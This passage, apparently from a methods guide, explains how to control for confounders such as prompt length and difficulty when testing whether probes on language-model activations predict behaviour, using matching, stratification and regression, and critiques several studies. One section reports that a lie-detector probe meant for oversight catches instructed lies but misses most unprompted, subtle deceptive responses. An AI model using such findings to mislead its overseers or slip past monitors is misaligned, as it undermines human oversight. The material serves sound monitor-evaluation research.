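Matching makes the groups comparable before any analysis. In exact matching, the researcher pairs each high-reading run with a low-reading run that has the same covariate values, and discards runs without a match. This suits covariates with few possible values, such as format.

Matching prompts by topic requires deciding which topics count as the same. *CG-Probes* (2026), which fits probes that grade patients' queries, pairs each query with a higher-grade variant on the same topic. Otherwise a probe could predict the grade by recognising the topic, since queries about liver metastases are easy to tell apart from queries about parking. The study also puts each cluster of topics entirely into the training, validation or evaluation set, so a probe can't benefit from having seen an evaluation topic before. The study pairs queries using their labels, whereas a test of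 whether readings predict behaviour would compare runs with high and low readings on the same topic.

Prompts rarely have exactly the same length, so researchers can use histogram matching. They divide length into bins and draw equal numbers of high-reading and low-reading runs from each bin, which gives both groups the same length distribution. In the shop's data, this means keeping 100 runs from each of the four combinations. The behaviour then appears in 80 of the 200 high-reading runs and 80 of the 200 low-reading ones. Matching leaves 600 of the 1,000 runs unused, whereas the Mantel–Haenszel method uses all of them. Researchers can also match on length when they build a dataset, as in one evaluation-awareness dataset.

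Runs in the same bin still differ in length, so some confounding remains. For example, suppose that lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on some scale, and that a prompt of length x has probability x of a high reading and, independently, probability x of the behaviour. Any difference in the behaviour's rate between high and low readings is then due entirely to length.

| Equal length bins | Average false gap within bins |
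|---|---|
| 1 (no binning) | 33 points |
| 2 | 11 points |
| 5 | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 0.7 points |

Splitting prompts into long and short leaves a third of the false association in place. Five bins remove over 90% of it here, but real prompt lengths usually have a long tail, so the top bin can be much wider than the others and leave more confounding. With a large sample, even a false gap of two points becomes statistically significant.

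Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, used five bins in an analysis of reasoning traces, the text that models write while working towards an answer. They compared behaviours rather than probe readings, using GPT-4o to mark which of nine behaviours appeared in each of 15,282 traces from 15 models. The "lift" of a behaviour is the accuracy of traces that show it minus the accuracy of traces that don't. For text-only models, the lift was +79.6 points for confidence calibration (expressing certainty that fits the strength of the reasoning) and −13.9 points for acknowledging uncertainty.

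Trace length might explain such differences, since a long trace has more room for any behaviour and may come from a harder problem. Nyandwi and colleagues therefore computed lift within word-count quintiles (five groups of roughly equal size), setting the boundaries separately for text-only and vision-language models. They left a result blank if fewer than 20 traces in a quintile showed the behaviour or fewer than 20 lacked it. Confidence calibration and use of appropriate domain knowledge still had the highest lift, and self-correction, hypothesis testing and acknowledging uncertainty still ranked low.

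They also used length quintiles to test whether "thinking" models, trained to reason at length, show more of those three low-ranking behaviours only because they write more. Among text-only models, thinking models still showed all three more often in every quintile except the shortest. Among vision-language models, they still showed more self-correction in four of the five quintiles, more acknowledgement of uncertainty in all five and more hypothesis testing in three. Length therefore accounts for only part of the difference.

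Comparing traces within length quintiles does not establish why the behaviours are associated with correct answers. Traces in the longest quintile may still differ widely in length, since the models' output limits ranged from 8,192 to 40,960 tokens. Trace length is also partly a result of behaviours such as self-correction, which adds words, so holding length constant could remove part of a real association or create a false one.

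The judge also saw the correct answer, which is a more serious problem. It marked confidence calibration in 84.7% of correct text-only traces and 0.6% of incorrect ones, and we can't tell by grouping traces by length how much knowing the answer influenced those labels. Nyandwi and colleagues respond that the judge rarely marked calibration (3.4%) in lucky guesses, where the answer was right but the reasoning was wrong. This partly addresses the problem, although the same judge decided which answers were lucky guesses.

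### When a stratum has only high or only low readings

Narrower bins reduce the remaining confounding but make it more likely that some bins contain only high or only low readings. Those bins fail the overlap condition and can't show whether the reading predicts behaviour.

The Mantel–Haenszel formula silently omits strata where the readings are all high or all low. Suppose the shop adds 200 very long prompts, all with high readings, and the behaviour appears in 180 of those runs. With no low-reading runs, c and d are 0, so the new stratum adds nothing to either sum and the odds ratio stays at 1. The result still describes only the original 1,000 runs, so it would be wrong to report that the probe adds nothing on very long prompts, where it hasn't been tested.

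There are several ways to proceed:

- Drop the strata without overlap, report how many runs remain, and limit the conclusion to the kinds of prompts they represent.
- Merge neighbouring strata until each has both high and low readings, accepting more confounding within them.
- Write or collect prompts to fill the gaps, such as very long prompts that are likely to give low readings.
- Use a regression to extrapolate from the strata that have overlap, which relies on the relationship having the same form elsewhere.

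Collecting more prompts is the best of these options if feasible, because it adds evidence where there was none. But if the probe mostly measures length, very long prompts with low readings may hardly exist, which is itself a reason to doubt that the reading carries information beyond length.

Researchers should check overlap before looking at the outcomes, because otherwise they may be tempted to choose the bins that make the probe look best. For one or two covariates, a table of the number of high and low readings in each stratum is enough. Researchers should also look for very uneven strata. A stratum with 400 high readings and 3 low ones has overlap, but the comparison within it depends on those 3 runs.

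### Prompted and unprompted lies

A pooled AUROC can hide that a probe works on one kind of case and fails on another. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example in a lie detector for Llama models. The detector is a linear probe applied to the middle layer at the last token of the response. Each test scenario gives the model sensitive information and a user's question. A response is deceptive if it misleads the user about that information.

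The researchers write that it is difficult to get deceptive responses from a model that has not been trained to deceive. They therefore added a random instruction to the system prompt, such as a request to be deceptive, and sampled until each scenario had one truthful and one deceptive response according to another model, GPT-4o-mini. Some deceptive responses arose with no such instruction. These unprompted lies made up 271 of the 2,979 deceptive test responses from the 8-billion-parameter model, or 9%. (The paper's description of how the data were generated gives a higher share, 27% to 29%.)

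The headline AUROC for this model was 0.94, with both kinds of lie pooled. Hollinsworth and colleagues then separated the two kinds and computed how often a deceptive response scored above the truthful response to the same scenario. For unprompted lies, the rate was 0.61 with a detector trained on the model's own responses and 0.54 with one trained on ready-made responses. For a 70-billion-parameter model with a headline AUROC of 0.98, the rates were 0.72 and 0.53. At the threshold intended for use, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's unprompted lies and 2% of the larger one's.

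AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.61 when the test was restricted to unprompted lies and compared responses within the same scenario instead of across all scenarios. The change in comparison can't explain the drop by itself, because prompted lies still scored between 0.90 and 1.00 within scenarios. The pooled AUROC was high mainly because only 9% of the lies in the test data were unprompted. A detector that ranked every prompted lie above every truthful response and guessed on the unprompted lies would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.95.

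One explanation is that the detector responds to the effects of the instruction. The model saw the instruction only while writing the response, but the instruction could have changed the response's style as well as its honesty. Several of the published deceptive responses contain stage directions, such as a nervous smile or a lowered voice, which a probe could detect without detecting deception itself.

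Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the unprompted lies are subtle. They mislead through omission, euphemism or selective framing, and some disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response. In one case about donation shipments, both responses disclosed the security breach and their readings differed by less than 0.01. Labelling errors by GPT-4o-mini would also pull the results for unprompted lies towards 0.5, particularly if borderline cases are the hardest to label. Comparing prompted and unprompted lies that conceal the same amount would help distinguish these explanations.

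Responses paired within a scenario can also differ in length. The smaller model's deceptive responses averaged 222 tokens and its truthful ones 274, so a probe reading at the end of the response could partly reflect length even when the prompt is the same.

### Many responses to one prompt

The finest possible stratum is a single prompt with many sampled responses. Every run in it has the same prompt, so comparing them controls for the prompt's length, topic, format and tone, along with every attribute that nobody thought to measure. Researchers can't control for the whole prompt by listing its features.

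Comparing runs of the same prompt only works with readings taken from the response, because end-of-prompt readings are the same on every run and each pair is a tie. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* notes that any score that depends only on the question has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5. A team that wants to stop violations before the model starts writing therefore can't use this method to test its probe.

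*It's the Problem, Not the Path* also describes how comparing a probe with a difficulty baseline can mislead. Researchers may estimate a question's difficulty for each attempt from the success rate of the other attempts. If a model succeeds on five of eight attempts, each successful attempt gets a baseline score of 4/7 and each failed one gets 5/7. Every failure then ranks above every success, so the baseline's within-question AUROC is 0. The right reference is 0.5, because any probe would seem impressive compared with 0.

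Fitting the probe also requires care, because activations can differ far more between prompts than between two responses to the same prompt. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) studied correct and incorrect answers from diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over repeated passes instead of writing it from left to right. In follow-up experiments, the study subtracted each problem's average activations from those of every attempt at that problem. It then fitted a difference-of-means direction, keeping all attempts at a problem in the same fold so that the test problems were new to the probe. Centring prevents the direction from using differences between easy and hard problems. However, the study reports the AUROC of the best layer and chose that layer on the same data, which tends to make the result too high.

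Responses to the same prompt can still differ in ways that confound the comparison. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question from a looped model, which passes its activations through the same layers several times. It used a probe on 48 tokens that almost always came before the model stated its final answer. On a set of 237 pairs, the probe scored the correct answer higher 71% of the time. But a classifier given only the words in those tokens, weighted by how distinctive they were, scored the correct answer higher 76% of the time.

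Timing appears to account for much of the probe's success. In 185 of the pairs, the correct answer reached its conclusion later than the incorrect one, and the probe was right in 76% of these. In the other 52 pairs, it was right in 52%, close to chance. The probe therefore gave little evidence of a hidden signal about correctness beyond the response's words and pace.

Nyandwi and colleagues also used repeated sampling and had a judge mark behaviours. They drew eight traces for each of 250 mathematics problems from a thinking model and from an instruct model, which has not had the same training in long reasoning. Both models had 4 billion parameters. For each problem, they subtracted the accuracy of the traces without a behaviour from the accuracy of those with it.

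| Behaviour | Thinking model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | +30.5 points (189 problems) | +51.8 points (145 problems) |
| Self-correction | +26.7 points (132) | +7.8 points (180) |
| Acknowledging uncertainty | +0.6 points (222) | −9.4 points (115) |

Across all text-only thinking models and benchmarks, traces that acknowledged uncertainty were 14.5 points less accurate than others. The near-zero difference within problems suggests that hard problems produced both the uncertainty and the errors. The comparison between these two figures is rough because they come from different sets of models and benchmarks. Problems that the model always solves also contribute a difference of zero, which pulls every average in the table towards zero. As the researchers point out, a trace that is already going well may both express appropriate confidence and reach the right answer,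 so comparing traces within a problem doesn't establish causation.

The numbers in brackets show how many of the 250 problems had overlap, with the behaviour present in some traces and absent from others. A test of readings against outcomes instead needs prompts with mixed outcomes, and these are scarce when the behaviour is rare. If a violation occurs in 2% of responses to every prompt, eight samples per prompt will produce at least one violation for only 15% of prompts. Getting at least one from half the prompts would take 35 samples per prompt. *Telling FIBS* sampled up to 16 responses per prompt, which is enough only for more common behaviours.

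A probe with a low within-prompt AUROC can still be useful. A monitor mostly has to compare runs on different prompts, and a reading that identifies risky prompts may help with that even if it doesn't predict which responses to those prompts will go wrong. When there is only one response per prompt, researchers can't estimate the within-prompt AUROC. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* recommends testing whether the score improves on a prediction made from the question alone. This test requires a model of how the question's features relate to the outcome.

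## Adjusting with regression and residuals

Stratifying by length, topic and format together soon leaves too few runs in each group. Regression adjusts for several covariates at once by fitting one equation to all the runs, but the researcher has to assume a form for each relationship, for example that violations rise linearly with prompt length.

### Partial correlation

The correlation coefficient r measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. The partial correlation measures the same thing after removing from both variables the part that a covariate predicts. With x for the reading, y for the outcome and z for the covariate, it is

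r(xy given z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / (√(1 − r(xz)²) × √(1 − r(yz)²)).

Suppose the online shop samples many responses to each prompt, and the outcome is the share of them that name a competitor. The reading correlates at 0.40 with this share and at 0.70 with prompt length, and the share correlates at 0.50 with prompt length. If length were the only link between the reading and the outcome, their correlation would be 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35. The partial correlation is the excess over this, 0.05, divided by √(1 − 0.70²) × √(1 − 0.50²), or about 0.62, which gives about 0.08.

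Length therefore accounts for most of the original correlation, and detecting the rest requires a much larger sample. About 25 prompts are enough for a correlation of 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level, but a partial correlation of 0.08 requires about 590. The partial correlation also depends heavily on the correlations used to calculate it. If the correlation between reading and length were 0.80 instead of 0.70, the partial correlation would be 0, and at 0.90 it would be −0.13.

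*Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* (2020) explains that the coefficient on the reading in a multiple regression has the same numerator as the partial correlation and differs only in scaling. If every variable has a standard deviation of 1, the coefficient here is 0.05 / (1 − 0.70²), or about 0.10. At the same prompt length, a reading one standard deviation higher goes with an outcome about a tenth of a standard deviation higher.

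### Regressing residuals on residuals

Residualising a variable means fitting a regression that predicts it from the covariates, then keeping only the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values. An example with four prompts shows how this relates to multiple regression.

| Length (hundreds of tokens) | Reading | Violation rate (%) | Reading residual | Violation residual |
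|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 15 | −1 | −5 |
| 3 | 5 | 31 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 41 | 1 | 1 |

The best-fitting straight lines predict a reading of 2 × length and a violation rate of 10 × length. Subtracting these predictions from the actual values gives the residuals in the last two columns. The slope of the violation residuals on the reading residuals is the sum of their row-by-row products divided by the sum of the squared reading residuals, or (3 + 5 − 1 + 1) / 4 = 2.

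A multiple regression on the original columns gives violation rate = 2 × reading + 6 × length. The coefficient on the reading is again 2, as in the regression on residuals, whereas leaving out length would give 4.5. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem guarantees that the multiple regression and the residual regression give the same coefficient for any dataset and any number of covariates. Ding (2020), in *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors*, stresses that the theorem is pure linear algebra and needs no assumption about how the data arose. The theorem therefore can't be used to check whether the covariates were the right ones.

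*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that residualising the predictor is crucial, but residualising the outcome is optional. In the example, regressing the original violation rates on the reading residuals still gives a slope of 2, whereas regressing the violation residuals on the original readings gives 0.33. A researcher who adjusts only the outcome for length would therefore underestimate the slope by a factor of six.

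Standard errors need more care than slopes. Software that receives only the residuals doesn't know how many covariates went into them, so it counts too many degrees of freedom. With 1,000 runs and a separate indicator for each of 400 topics, Ding's formula implies that the usual standard error would be about 23% too small. Fitting the full regression avoids the problem. If the data include several runs of the same prompt, the standard errors should also allow for the resemblance between them, which cluster-robust standard errors do. (Mixed-effects models are another way to handle repeated runs.)

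Ding also shows that when the covariate in a linear regression is a set of strata, the coefficient on a high-or-low reading is a weighted average of the differences within strata. Each stratum's weight is proportional to its share of the runs multiplied by e × (1 − e), where e is the share of its readings that are high, so a stratum without overlap gets a weight of 0. Suppose the shop has 500 short prompts, of which 10% have high readings, and 500 long ones, of which 50% do. If high readings go with 20 more points of rule-breaking on short prompts and no difference on long ones, the average difference over all prompts is 10 points. The regression coefficient is only 5.3 points, because the long prompts get almost three times the weight of the short ones.

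### Yes-or-no outcomes

Most outcomes in probe studies are yes or no, such as whether one response broke a rule. A straight line can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1, so researchers usually fit a logistic regression:

log(odds of the behaviour) = β₀ + β₁ × reading + β₂ × length + further covariates.

Raising the reading by one unit, with the covariates held fixed, multiplies the odds by e^β₁. For example, a β₁ of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1.65, which raises a probability of 10% to about 15% and one of 50% to about 62%. Like the odds ratios in the stratified comparison, β₁ can change when a covariate is added to the regression, even if that covariate is not a confounder. Comparing predicted probabilities with and without the covariate is therefore safer than comparing coefficients.

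*Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses this kind of regression with a model's self-ratings in place of probe readings. For each model and each rating, such as the effort an item requires, it fits one logistic regression on prompt and response length and a second that adds the rating. It reports the rating's coefficient and the rise in McFadden's pseudo-R², which measures how much better a regression fits than one with no predictors. Every rating kept some predictive value after controlling for length. But the ratings were only weakly correlated with length, so length could have explained little of their success. The largest correlation with prompt length on the normal set of items was 0.29, for effort.

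Linear regression is a reasonable way to estimate differences in rates for a yes-or-no outcome, but its ordinary standard errors assume that the outcome's variance is constant. The variance is actually 0.09 where the rate is 10% and 0.25 where it is 50%. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulated 5,000 datasets for each of several kinds of error and found that unequal variance was a more serious problem than errors that don't follow a normal distribution. Robust standard errors, which use each observation's squared residual, stayed close to the true values. In the book's example on international aid, using them changed the t-statistic for log population from −8.25 to about −4.5.

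### Curved relationships and interactions

A partial correlation removes only the linear influence of a covariate. If the variables are jointly normal, a partial correlation of zero implies that the reading and the outcome are conditionally independent, so the reading doesn't help predict the outcome once the covariate is known. Without joint normality, a partial correlation of zero doesn't imply this, and one above zero may be due entirely to a nonlinear effect of the covariate that the linear adjustment didn't remove.

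Suppose prompt lengths are spread evenly over some range, and the probe reading and the rate of rule-breaking are both higher for the longest tenth of prompts but don't otherwise depend on length. Suppose also that being in that tenth correlates at 0.6 with both the reading and rule-breaking, and that nothing else links the two. The raw correlation between the reading and rule-breaking is then 0.36. Length explains all of it, but controlling for length as a straight line reduces it only to 0.29. Controlling for an indicator of the longest tenth reduces it to 0.

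Researchers can account for nonlinear effects of length by adding its logarithm, squared length, indicators for length bins or a spline (a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces) to the regression. If the coefficient on the probe reading keeps shrinking as the length terms become more flexible, the simpler versions did not remove all the confounding from length.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) checked for nonlinear effects of prompt length in a different way. It used activations from before the model had written anything to predict whether the model's code would pass or fail. The AUROC was 0.881 with the original activations and 0.842 after a linear regression had removed prompt length from every coordinate. Because linear residualising can leave nonlinear traces of length in the activations, the paper also tested predictors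 that used length alone. Logistic regression reached only 0.657, and a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network also scored well below 0.842. Length in any form is therefore an unlikely explanation for the result, but the coding problem's difficulty or topic could still explain it.

That study residualised the activations, whereas the four-prompt example residualised the reading. For a linear probe with fixed weights, the two are equivalent because the reading is a weighted sum of the activations. But a probe refitted after residualising can have a different direction. If it succeeds, that shows the activations contain information beyond length, though the original reading may not have reflected that information.

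Regression also assumes that the reading has the same slope for every kind of prompt unless the equation includes an interaction, a term that multiplies the reading by a covariate:

log(odds) = β₀ + β₁ × reading + β₂ × long + β₃ × reading × long,

where "long" is 1 for long prompts and 0 for short ones. The slope is β₁ on short prompts and β₁ + β₃ on long ones. With β₁ = 0.8 and β₃ = −0.8, the probe works only on short prompts, while a regression without the interaction would report a single slope somewhere in between. Ding mentions interactions between the treatment and every stratum as a remedy for the weighting problem in linear regression, since the researcher can then average the differences using each stratum's actual share of the runs.

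Whether there is an interaction can depend on whether effects are measured as odds ratios or as differences in rates. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 10% of runs with low readings and 20% with high readings on short prompts, and in 40% and 60% on long prompts. The odds ratio is 2.25 in both groups, so a logistic regression finds no interaction, but the difference in rates is 10 percentage points on short prompts and 20 on long ones. The difference in rates is usually more informative for a monitor, which has to catch as many bad runs as possible.

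### Sentence length and the number of propositions

Length can be a better predictor than a probe without explaining why the probe works. Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, asked whether sentence embeddings, the vectors a model computes to represent whole sentences, contain the number of propositions (minimal, self-contained units of meaning) in each sentence. Human annotators had already divided 6,093 Wikipedia sentences into propositions, and longer sentences tended to have more.

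Li and colleagues fitted linear probes to embeddings from three models, using 5,062 sentences for training and 539 others for testing. They compared the probes with the token count and with two rule-based counters from linguistics. All correlations are rank correlations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Predictor | Correlation with proposition count | Partial correlation, given token count | Same-length pairs in the right order |
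|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 0.810 | −0.042 (−0.070 to 0.068) | Undefined |
| Idea-density counter | 0.659 | −0.179 (−0.262 to −0.086) | 42% |
| Predicate counter | 0.570 | −0.064 (−0.152 to 0.029) | 48% |
| MiniLM probe | 0.827 | 0.490 (0.414 to 0.556) | 70% |
| Qwen3 0.6B probe | 0.768 | 0.399 (0.317 to 0.472) | 67% |
| Qwen3 4B probe | 0.789 | 0.455 (0.372 to 0.527) | 71% |

Token count had a higher raw correlation than two of the three probes. Its partial correlation is near zero by construction, because it is the covariate being controlled for. The two rule-based counters are the more informative comparison. Both had substantial raw correlations, but neither kept a positive association after controlling for token count, while all three probes did.

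The last column shows the percentage of 2,341 sentence pairs put in the right order by number of propositions. Guessing would get 50%, and the probes got 67% to 71%. The two sentences in each pair have the same number of tokens, so the probes' results can't be due to a nonlinear effect of length that the partial correlation missed.

The study therefore gives strong evidence that embeddings contain information about the number of propositions beyond what token count explains. But that number depends on the sentence and the annotators, not on anything a model does, so the study doesn't test whether any reading predicts behaviour. Both of its checks would work just as well with a behavioural outcome.

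Li and colleagues also describe a pilot study that they retracted. It used only 48 sentences, far fewer than the number of embedding dimensions, and they had fitted a preprocessing step on the same sentences they used for evaluation. As a result, the probe could largely reproduce the label of each held-out sentence. The pilot gave partial correlations of 0.58 for a newer embedding model and 0.14 for an older one, MiniLM, but in the main study MiniLM had the highest partial correlation of the three models. Controlling for length can't correct for test data leaking into the probe, so researchers should fit any preprocessing, including the regressions used for residualising, on training data alone.

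### The Qwen3-14B reasoning study

Residualising can also remove too much. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, represents three types of reasoning differently. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks and labelled every question with the type of reasoning its benchmark was designed for:

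- LogiQA 2.0: deductive reasoning, with four answer options.
- ARC-Challenge: inductive reasoning, with four answer options.
- αNLI: abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation), with two answer options.

Sahoo and colleagues fitted a linear probe at the last prompt token of layer 32, and it identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy. They then used ridge regression (linear regression that penalises large weights) to predict the activations from three covariates (source benchmark, number of options and response length). They subtracted these predictions from the activations and fitted the probe again on the residuals. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They concluded that the separation between reasoning types was entirely an artefact of task format and that no geometry specific to reasoning remained.

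The conclusion doesn't follow, because each source benchmark corresponds to exactly one reasoning type. Every LogiQA question is labelled "deductive", and no other question is. Apart from the slight shrinkage of ridge regression, regressing the activations on the source and keeping the residuals subtracts each benchmark's average, which is also the average for its reasoning type. If one coordinate of the activations recorded the reasoning type perfectly, with 0 for deductive, 1 for inductive and 2 for abductive, subtracting the averages would leave that coordinate at 0 on every run.

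The probe fails on the residuals for the same reason. A logistic regression separates balanced classes by differences between their averages, and if the averages are identical, its best fit on the training data gives every coordinate a weight of zero. Accuracy would therefore have fallen to about chance whether the model represented reasoning type, benchmark vocabulary or both. Sahoo and colleagues partly acknowledge this in their limitations, where they write that controlling for source may remove genuine signal. They leave an analysis that controls only for option count and response length to future work.

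The original 100% accuracy is equally uninformative about reasoning. A probe for the source benchmark also reached 100%, which was inevitable because its labels divide the questions in exactly the same way. The study shows that researchers can't infer a representation of reasoning types from data like these, and its recommendation to report how well a probe predicts the source is sound. But the data can't show that such a representation is absent either. To show that, the study would need questions where the reasoning type varies within a source.

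Another reason response length is a poor covariate here is that the researchers recorded the activations before the model wrote anything. Controlling for a later variable like length could remove part of the difference under study. In this analysis, controlling for length made little practical difference because controlling for source had already removed the source averages.

The evidence on option count is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Option count identifies every αNLI question, so a classifier using only option count could reach 66.7% by guessing between the other two types. The paper reports 33.3% for this classifier, which suggests a fault in the analysis. When Sahoo and colleagues restricted the data to the two benchmarks with four options, the probe remained nearly perfect. The remaining cues could include topic, vocabulary and LogiQA's introductory passages, not all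 of which are format in the narrow sense of layout.

Sahoo and colleagues also ran a steering experiment, adding a direction to the model's activations while it answered. The direction ran from the average activations for one reasoning type to the average for another. They tried it on at most 15 questions the model had previously answered wrongly. Accuracy was 40.0% with this direction and averaged 31.7% with 20 random directions of the same size. The p-value was 0.286, which corresponds to five of the 20 random directions doing at least as well.

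They treat this null result as confirmation that the geometry has no functional link to reasoning, but the experiment was too small to show this. With 15 questions, the difference between 40.0% and 31.7% is little more than one question. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the result could be significant only if the chosen direction had a larger effect than every random one. The direction also contained every other average difference between the benchmarks, so even a clear effect would have been hard to attribute to reasoning type.

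A related regression method makes this kind of overlap easier to see. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) use an "encoding probe", which predicts activations from features of the input rather than features from activations. They drop each set of features in turn and measure how much more of the variation in the activations goes unexplained. With the reasoning data, dropping either reasoning type or source while keeping the other would leave no more variation unexplained, so a researcher would see that the data can't separate the two. Shen and colleagues note that the method is still observational and can't establish causes.

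### Noisily measured covariates

Even a well-chosen covariate removes only part of the confounding if the researcher measures it with error. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. Over 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, still highly significant. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variance reflected the actual temperature and the rest was noise.

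The same can happen with probes. Suppose a prompt's difficulty has a correlation of 0.7 with the reading and 0.7 with the model's failures, and explains the whole association between them. The raw correlation is then 0.49. Noise in the measure of difficulty multiplies each of its correlations by the square root of its reliability, which leaves the following partial correlations:

| Reliability of the difficulty measure | Partial correlation between reading and failure |
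|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 |
| 0 (pure noise) | 0.49 |

Every value below the first row is false evidence for the probe. A larger sample makes the problem worse, because it reduces random error without reducing this bias. At a reliability of 0.8, about 150 prompts are enough to make the false correlation of 0.16 significant. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a test at the 5% level would wrongly find that a predictor adds something beyond a confounder. When correlations with the confounder were 0.3 and both measures had a reliability of 0.8, the rate was 16% for 3,000 observations. With a reliability of 0.4, it was 48%.

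Token count measures length with essentially no error. Topic labels from a classifier, difficulty ratings from a judge model, tone scores and success rates estimated from repeated attempts are all noisy. If prompts' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an estimate from n attempts has a reliability of n / (n + 2), which is 0.8 for eight attempts and 0.5 for two. Token count can also be a noisy measure of something other than length, such as how deeply a prompt buries an instruction.

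Noise also affects comparisons between probes. Two noisy readings of the same quantity can each predict the outcome after controlling for the other, because each contains some information about the quantity that the other has lost. This result therefore doesn't show that the probes detect different things. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that if two measures of the same quantity have reliabilities of 0.8, and that quantity has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, both measures will be significant more than 65% of the time in a sample of 300.

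They recommend structural equation modelling, which treats the true covariate as an unobserved variable and uses several measurements of it to estimate the measurement noise. For example, three judge models could rate each prompt's difficulty independently, although any errors they share would still be counted as real difficulty. With only one measurement, the researcher can assume a range of reliabilities and report how the conclusion changes.

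Correcting for noise in a single covariate takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose the covariate in the opening example were a judge's difficulty rating instead of prompt length, with the same correlations of 0.40, 0.70 and 0.50. The correction divides the product 0.70 × 0.50 by the rating's reliability. With a reliability of 0.875, the product becomes 0.40, the same as the raw correlation, so the partial correlation falls from 0.08 to 0. With a reliability of 0.8, the partial correlation is −0.07.

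## Testing whether the reading adds anything to what the text shows

A regression coefficient describes the runs used to fit it. To measure more directly how much a probe's reading helps on new runs, researchers can compare outcome predictions made with and without it. This comparison also works when the text is described in much more detail than a few covariates allow, for example by word counts or another language model's assessment.

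### Nested prediction

In nested prediction, researchers fit two models on the same training runs. The first predicts the outcome from the covariates alone, and the second from the covariates and the reading. They then compare how well the two models predict the outcome on held-out runs, because an extra predictor almost always improves the fit on the training runs, even if it is pure noise.

Log loss is one way to score the predictions. For each run, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to what happened. A forecast of a 70% chance of a violation has a loss of 0.36 if the violation occurs and 1.20 if it doesn't. The model's log loss is the average over runs, and lower is better.

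Suppose half of the online shop's prompts are short and half are long, half the readings in each group are high, and the assistant names a competitor at these rates:

| Prompts | Low reading | High reading | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Long | 50% | 70% | 60% |

A model given only the length predicts a probability of 20% or 60%, which gives a log loss of 0.587 and an AUROC of 0.71. Adding the reading improves these to 0.560 and 0.76. Both measures are worth reporting because log loss, unlike AUROC, penalises probabilities that are too high or too low.

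Comparing the reading alone with the covariates alone can be misleading. In this example, the reading alone has an AUROC of 0.60, well below the 0.71 for length, but the reading clearly adds information.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* used nested prediction to test whether activations help predict if an answer will be correct. On 680 synthetic logic questions, adding activations from the text before the final-answer line to a baseline of length and token confidence raised the AUROC by 0.111 (95% interval 0.056 to 0.169). But in 56% of the answers to 510 of those questions, the correct conclusion already appeared in that text, so the probe may have partly detected an answer the model had already given.

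The gain also depended on the baseline. When the baseline also included proof depth and prompt length, the activations still added 0.106 on the 680 questions, but only 0.032 (−0.031 to 0.098) on 599 new ones. In a stricter test, the probe used only the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. It reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. On 1,164 further questions, however, token confidence and simple features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the activations. Adding the activations to that baseline gained about 0.05, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

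A stronger baseline can also increase the gain from adding a predictor. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) predicted the scores of four language models on 6,550 questions, using text length and three other properties of each question. Adding the three properties to length alone increased the reduction in held-out log loss from 0.60% to 0.74%. Adding them to a baseline that also included the task and the language model increased it from 5.83% to 6.38%. Large differences between tasks had probably obscured the properties' contribution in the first comparison.

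### Text-only baselines

Researchers can replace the covariates with increasingly capable predictors that use only the text.

| Baseline | What it means if the reading adds to it |
|---|---|
| Length | The reading does more than track length |
| Word or character counts | It does more than track vocabulary and phrasing |
| Text embeddings | It does more than track the meaning that this encoder captures |
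| Language-model judge | It contains something this judge failed to extract |

The text so far determines the probe's reading, so none of these results would show that the reading contains information missing from the text. Any gain over the baseline also depends on how good the baseline is. For a fair comparison, the baseline should get the same text, training labels and amount of tuning as the probe.

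Word counts are usually converted to TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) scores, which give more weight to words that few texts contain. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared probes for harmful requests with several simple baselines. The training data was XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process and another asks how to kill a person. The second test set, OR-Bench, came from other authors and was not used in training.

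| Predictor | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | 0.508 | Not reported |
| Single words | 0.679 | Not reported |
| Character sequences | 0.728 | 0.640 |
| Probes (range over four models) | 0.878 to 0.931 | 0.669 to 0.840 |

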